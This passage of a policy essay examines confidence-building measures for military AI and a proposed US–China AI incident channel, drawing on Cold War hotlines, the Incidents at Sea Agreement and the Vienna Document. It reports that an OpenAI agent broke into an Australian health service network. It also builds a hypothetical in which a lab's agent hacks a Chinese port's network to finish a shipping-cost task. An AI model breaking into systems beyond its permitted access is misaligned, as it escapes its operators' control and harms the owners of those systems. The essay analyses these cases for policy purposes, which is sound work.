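More than 160 states joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia. A ban that some powerful countries have not joined is least secure where a member borders one of them. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to ban than mines because they are harder to identify. Two drones that look the same may differ only in whether their software requires a human decision.

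The choice is different for CBMs because they are most useful between countries that might fight each other. The 45 states on the Spanish list include Pakistan but not India, Ukraine but not Russia, and South Korea but not North Korea. Greece and Türkiye are a rare pair of armed rivals that both endorsed the text. Adding ten more friendly countries would make the list look stronger without helping any of the other pairs. A bilateral agreement would be more useful to them than a declaration endorsed by 60 states.

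A broad agreement could still set a minimum that rivals could build on. For example, every state might name an office to receive warnings about military AI, and Greece and Türkiye might separately agree to hold practice calls and keep their drones a set distance apart. The Political Declaration worked a little like this, with general principles for everyone and closer discussions among those who attended the later meetings.

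Drafters can also make a promise narrower instead of weaker. A duty to report all serious failures of autonomous weapons would involve so many secrets that governments would insist on exemptions. A promise to answer another state's call within an hour after an autonomous craft has caused a collision would cover far fewer events and need not reveal how the craft works. Governments would have less reason to add qualifiers such as "where appropriate", and everyone would know whether a state had kept its word.

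## Whether measures cheap enough to accept reduce risk

A navy gives up little by promising to answer a call within an hour, so a rival may well agree to do the same. Critics object that such a promise may also achieve little, because governments readily accept measures that don't change their plans. The US–China incident channel is open to this objection because, as Lonergan points out, it has no means of enforcement or verification. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes crisis channels with China because they would not constrain American AI development, and warns against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits.

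### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer is that leaders know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and have reasons to misrepresent both. A state preparing an attack can say it wants peace just as easily as a state that does want it, so the statement reveals little. Such statements, which have no direct consequences for the speaker, are called cheap talk. In later work, Fearon writes that leaders can make a message more credible by taking an expensive step immediately, such as moving troops, or by making a public promise that would be politically damaging to break.

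Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies this idea to reassurance. Kydd distinguishes trustworthy states, which prefer to cooperate if others do, from untrustworthy ones, which would rather exploit that cooperation. A concession can show which kind of state is making it if it is too large for an untrustworthy state to make but small enough for a trustworthy one to risk. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions in place.

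A state learns little from its rival's acceptance of a hotline if hostile states would accept one almost as readily as peaceful ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is peaceful. If 95 per cent of peaceful states and 90 per cent of hostile ones would accept a hotline, acceptance raises that estimate only to 51 per cent (0.95/1.85). If 60 per cent of peaceful states but only 10 per cent of hostile ones would accept inspections, acceptance raises it to 86 per cent (0.6/0.7).

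### Why a hotline need not prove good intentions

A hotline can still be useful, because its main purpose is to help two governments avoid a war that neither wants. Accurate messages help both, since each otherwise has to guess what the other is doing. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk, meaning messages the sender gives up nothing by sending, can convey more information when the two sides' interests are closer. Such a message can be believable if neither side gains from misleading the other.

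CNAS (2026) argues that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding unintended escalation and considers military AI the most tractable subject for their talks.

This argument does not apply to a state that has attacked on purpose, which may gain by calling the attack an accident. If the argument is right, measures that require little sacrifice from states should help with accidents between states that want to avoid war, but do little to stop deliberate aggression. If the critics are right, these measures should make little difference even to accidents.

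### The Moscow–Washington hotline in 1967

According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages by telegraph runner during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline that followed in 1963 was a teleprinter link. Leaders first used it in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that morning, and the two sides exchanged about 20 messages over six days.

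On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, killing 34 people. American carrier aircraft flew towards the ship, and the crews of nearby Soviet vessels could have mistaken this for American entry into the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. The hotline worked as intended. Johnson had no reason to lie, and Soviet forces could check what he said by watching where the aircraft went.

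Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson's advisers moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and the fighting stopped that day. The hotline carried the threat quickly, but its contribution to the ceasefire is unclear because the United States was also pressing Israel to stop, and Israel had captured most of the territory it wanted in Syria. The *Liberty* message is better evidence that the hotline helped, although nobody can know whether Soviet commanders would have reacted dangerously without it.

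### Rules for warships after 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed weapons at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals. It also set up a direct channel between the navies for complaints and a yearly meeting to review incidents.

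Commonly cited American figures put serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. A general improvement in relations around the time of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement may explain part of the fall. But relations worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and incidents did not return to their earlier level, which makes it more likely that the agreement had a lasting effect. The figures are rough because officers had to decide which encounters were serious, and the two navies did not publish a complete joint record.

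The agreement was less effective when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Two Soviet ships, whose captains had orders to force them out, deliberately bumped them. Both sides understood what was happening, so better communication would not have removed the cause of the encounter.

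The agreement regulated manoeuvres that captains could see and had been trained to judge. The proposed rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft would share this advantage, but an AI incident channel that only carries messages would not.

### How the Vienna Document failed in Ukraine

The Vienna Document requires states to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. Russia and Belarus said that 12,700 troops would take part in their Zapad exercise in September 2017, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Western estimates ranged from about 60,000 to more than 100,000. Much of the difference depended on whether to count other Russian exercises held at about the same time. A government can stay below a threshold by treating one large exercise as several smaller ones.

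A state can also get around the rules by holding a snap exercise, because it does not have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise that its own troops did not know about in advance. In February 2014, Russia began a snap exercise with about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking control of Crimea.

The Vienna Document also lets a state ask a neighbour to explain unusual military activity. Ukraine did so in February 2022, as Russian troops gathered around its borders. Russia did not explain or attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested, and it invaded on 24 February. The main warning of the invasion came from American intelligence and commercial satellites, which had already revealed the build-up. Russia's refusal to explain gave other governments one more reason to worry.

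After the invasion, Russia stopped taking part in the document's annual exchange of military data. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to update the document for AI soon, because the war has destroyed so much trust. But Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches during the war. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence that continuing a CBM in tense times can itself be reassuring. Moscow had little to gain from letting Washington mistake a missile test for a nuclear attack, and much more to gain from hiding preparations for an invasion.

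### Calls that China did not answer

China left calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline unanswered after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. The separate defence telephone link went unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon crisis of 2023, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls on that link also require 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow for many AI incidents.

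On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing seems to have treated talking as a favour it could withhold in protest, whereas Washington considered it most important when relations were bad.

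Swaine (2024), in *Avoiding the Abyss*, counts nine major political-military crises between the United States and China since 1949 and examines how the two countries differ on preventing and managing crises. Chinese officials have often argued that the United States should stop the activities that cause dangerous encounters, such as surveillance near China's coast. They may therefore see a hotline as a way for the United States to continue those activities more safely.

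China has accepted calls at other times. Responsible Statecraft's *Were the US and China really on the brink of war* (2021) recounts a report that General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to calm fears of an American attack. China had an immediate interest in these calls because it wanted to know whether it was in danger. Beijing had less to learn from Austin in the balloon crisis because the United States had already shot the balloon down.

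None of the unanswered calls led to war. The two governments had embassies and other ways to communicate, and neither wanted to fight over a balloon or a collision. The missed calls therefore show that a hotline can fail when needed, but not how much danger the failure added.

The record mostly fits the argument for coordination. Measures that required little sacrifice probably helped when both governments wanted to avoid an accident and could understand or observe what was happening. They failed when one government wanted to use force or hide its preparations, and sometimes when it wanted to express anger by refusing to talk.

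### If an American agent entered a Chinese port's network

In a hypothetical case, an American laboratory gives an AI agent an internal task on shipping costs. The agent cannot find the data it needs, so it breaks into the network of a Chinese port, much as OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian health service. The Chinese navy also uses the port, and relations over Taiwan are tense.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, a government could have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. The port incident would be less urgent, but it could become more serious if the agent disrupted the navy's communications.

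Someone has to detect the intrusion before anyone can report it. The laboratory may not notice it for weeks, as happened in the Australian case. The port's engineers may find it sooner and alert Beijing. If Chinese officials then contact Washington, the Americans they reach may know nothing about it.

The intrusion would also be hard to attribute. The commands might come from a commercial data centre that rents machines to customers in many countries. A criminal group or another state could also make an attack appear American. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* considers the related danger of a third party using AI-enhanced cyber attacks on nuclear early-warning systems. The laboratory's records could show that its agent sent the commands and what task the agent had, but the Chinese investigators would not have those records.

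The laboratory must then decide to tell the American government. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that some recent breaches became known only because companies reported them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers define incidents in advance and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, as operators do in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would give the government more to report through the channel. But the laboratory would still have commercial reasons to delay, because a notice could reveal the abilities of an unreleased model.

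Officials in Washington could stop the message for military reasons. The agent might have used a software flaw that American intelligence agencies also wanted to use. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for its own operations. If officials told China how the agent got in, the port could close that route to American spies as well. They might instead send a vague warning that protected the secret but gave the port little help.

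Finally, Chinese officials would have to believe the warning. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft, although experts Lim and Kok consulted also saw room to cooperate on shared cybersecurity weaknesses. An American spy agency that had deliberately broken into the port might send the same warning as a laboratory that had lost control of an agent.

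Suppose Chinese analysts think an accident is 40 per cent likely. They expect Washington to explain a real accident 90 per cent of the time, but also expect it to use the same explanation to cover up a deliberate attack 60 per cent of the time. When the explanation arrives, their estimate rises only to 50 per cent:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

Now suppose the warning lists every machine the agent entered and every password it copied. Sending this list would end a spy agency's access to the port, so the analysts might expect a spy agency to send it only 10 per cent of the time. Their estimate would then rise to 86 per cent. Even though joining the channel requires little sacrifice, a detailed warning sent through it can be credible because a spy agency would lose so much by sending one. The details would also help the port's engineers remove the agent's access, even if the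 analysts remained suspicious.

The sender could also build credibility before a crisis. Shoker and colleagues suggest in their 2024 article that a government's claim of a malfunction is more credible if it has already disclosed the weakness that caused it. Disclosing an ordinary software fault is easier than disclosing a weakness in a weapon, which an enemy could exploit.

The channel works only if an incident is detected, attributed and reported, and the report is believed, all in time. If each of these four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the channel would succeed in only about 41 per cent of incidents (0.8⁴).

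### When to send a warning

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond. A technical failure could therefore look like an attack, according to EconoTimes' account of the article. In the port example, American officials might consider an intrusion too minor to report if it did no damage, while Chinese officials might see it as preparation for war.

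A low threshold would produce many trivial warnings, which officials might start to ignore, while a high one would leave out incidents that seem minor to the country responsible but alarming to the other. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose thresholds for identifying incidents that require governments to work together. They stress that someone must have the data to tell whether a case meets the threshold, and that a pattern of incidents may matter as well as a single one.

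One workable threshold would cover any agent that gains unauthorized access to the network of an essential service in the other country. Investigators in either country could confirm the access without knowing the model's size or training method. The governments could require an initial warning even if the developer was unsure what had happened, and let the developer correct the details later.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks to define incidents, exchange information, agree how to notify each other and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials and company representatives would take part. The proposal is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. That agreement did not prevent the 2001 aircraft collision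 near Hainan, and China cancelled a round of its talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But the talks resumed in 2024, which supports Godek and Elmgren's view that narrow, regular exchanges can survive disputes.

Miotto draws on the Vienna Document's rules for "hazardous incidents of a military nature". The state whose forces are involved should explain what happened, and any affected state can ask for clarification. Each state has a contact point for this purpose. After an incident involving AI, a state could report the location, the kind of weapon and the effect, such as a drone crossing a border, without revealing the software.

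A similar right to ask on the US–China channel would let the Chinese government start the exchange in the port example. Miotto's proposal covers military equipment such as tanks and aircraft, so governments would have to adapt it for a civilian agent. A right to ask also would not compel an honest answer, as Ukraine found in 2022.

Miotto takes some encouragement from the 16 voluntary cybersecurity measures that OSCE states adopted between 2013 and 2016, which include exchanging policies and reporting software vulnerabilities. He expects hostile states to be more willing to share doctrines than to let each other observe cyber exercises. That limits what states could demand through an AI channel at first, but discussing doctrine could still help each side interpret a later warning.

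Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Washington and Beijing could discuss incidents that are already public before deciding exactly what each must disclose. The Australian breach would be a good practice case because they could discuss whether it met a proposed threshold without revealing any new secrets.

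ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that exchanges that require little of the US or China could lead to deeper technical and political cooperation. Europe's military confidence-building measures did become more demanding between 1975 and the 1990s, but by the 1990s the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for secrecy. Practice with small exchanges can make larger ones easier to run, but it may not make either government willing to accept them.

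### What would count as success

If nobody uses a channel, there may have been no serious incidents, companies may have missed them, or officials may have decided not to report them. The absence of a crisis is also weak evidence that the channel reduces risk. If the chance of an accidental crisis without the channel were 5 per cent each year, there would still be a 77 per cent chance of five years without one (0.95⁵).

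Other observations would be more informative, although each could mislead.

| Observation | Why it matters | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Both offices quickly answer surprise test calls | The line is staffed and working | Staff may need permission to speak in a real crisis |
| A government reports an incident before the victim finds it | The sender accepts embarrassment that it might have avoided | It may expect the news to leak |
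| Warnings continue during a dispute over Taiwan | The channel can survive political tension | The incidents may be too minor to matter |
| The channel carried most incidents that later come to light | Reporting is fairly complete | Some incidents may remain undiscovered |
| Officials delay retaliation after receiving a message | The channel may have prevented escalation | They might have waited anyway |

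Records of such decisions would be the most direct evidence, but governments may keep them secret for decades. In the meantime, officials could run exercises in which one group receives warnings through the channel and a similar group does not. The case for the channel would be stronger if the first group identified accidents more accurately and retaliated less often, though the exercises would not show whether leaders under real pressure would use the channel.

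### How a channel could increase the danger

Legislators or military planners might mistake an announced channel for a working safeguard. A government that expected a warning before any serious incident might spend less on its own intrusion detection, or give AI agents more freedom near sensitive systems. Al-Sayed also worries that a channel between states could draw attention away from companies' responsibility for preventing failures.

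A channel can also make innocent silence look suspicious. In the port example, analysts who expected Washington to explain 90 per cent of accidents would lower their estimate of the probability of an accident from 40 to 14 per cent if no message came. But Washington might be silent because the laboratory had not noticed the intrusion. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that silence is not evidence of an attack, although analysts might find that hard to accept in a crisis.

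Hostile governments can also lie through private channels. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov carried assurances to Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. American reconnaissance photographs later revealed the missiles. A government could likewise blame a deliberate cyber attack on an uncontrolled AI agent, and continue the attack while the other side delays its response.

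An honest exchange can also help a future attacker. When the port's engineers describe what they found, they reveal which parts of the intrusion they failed to detect. They could reveal less by asking for an explanation before disclosing their own evidence, then checking the answer against it. If the sender said it had shut the agent down, they could check whether the commands had stopped. They should still change passwords and isolate affected machines immediately, because both precautions make sense whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.
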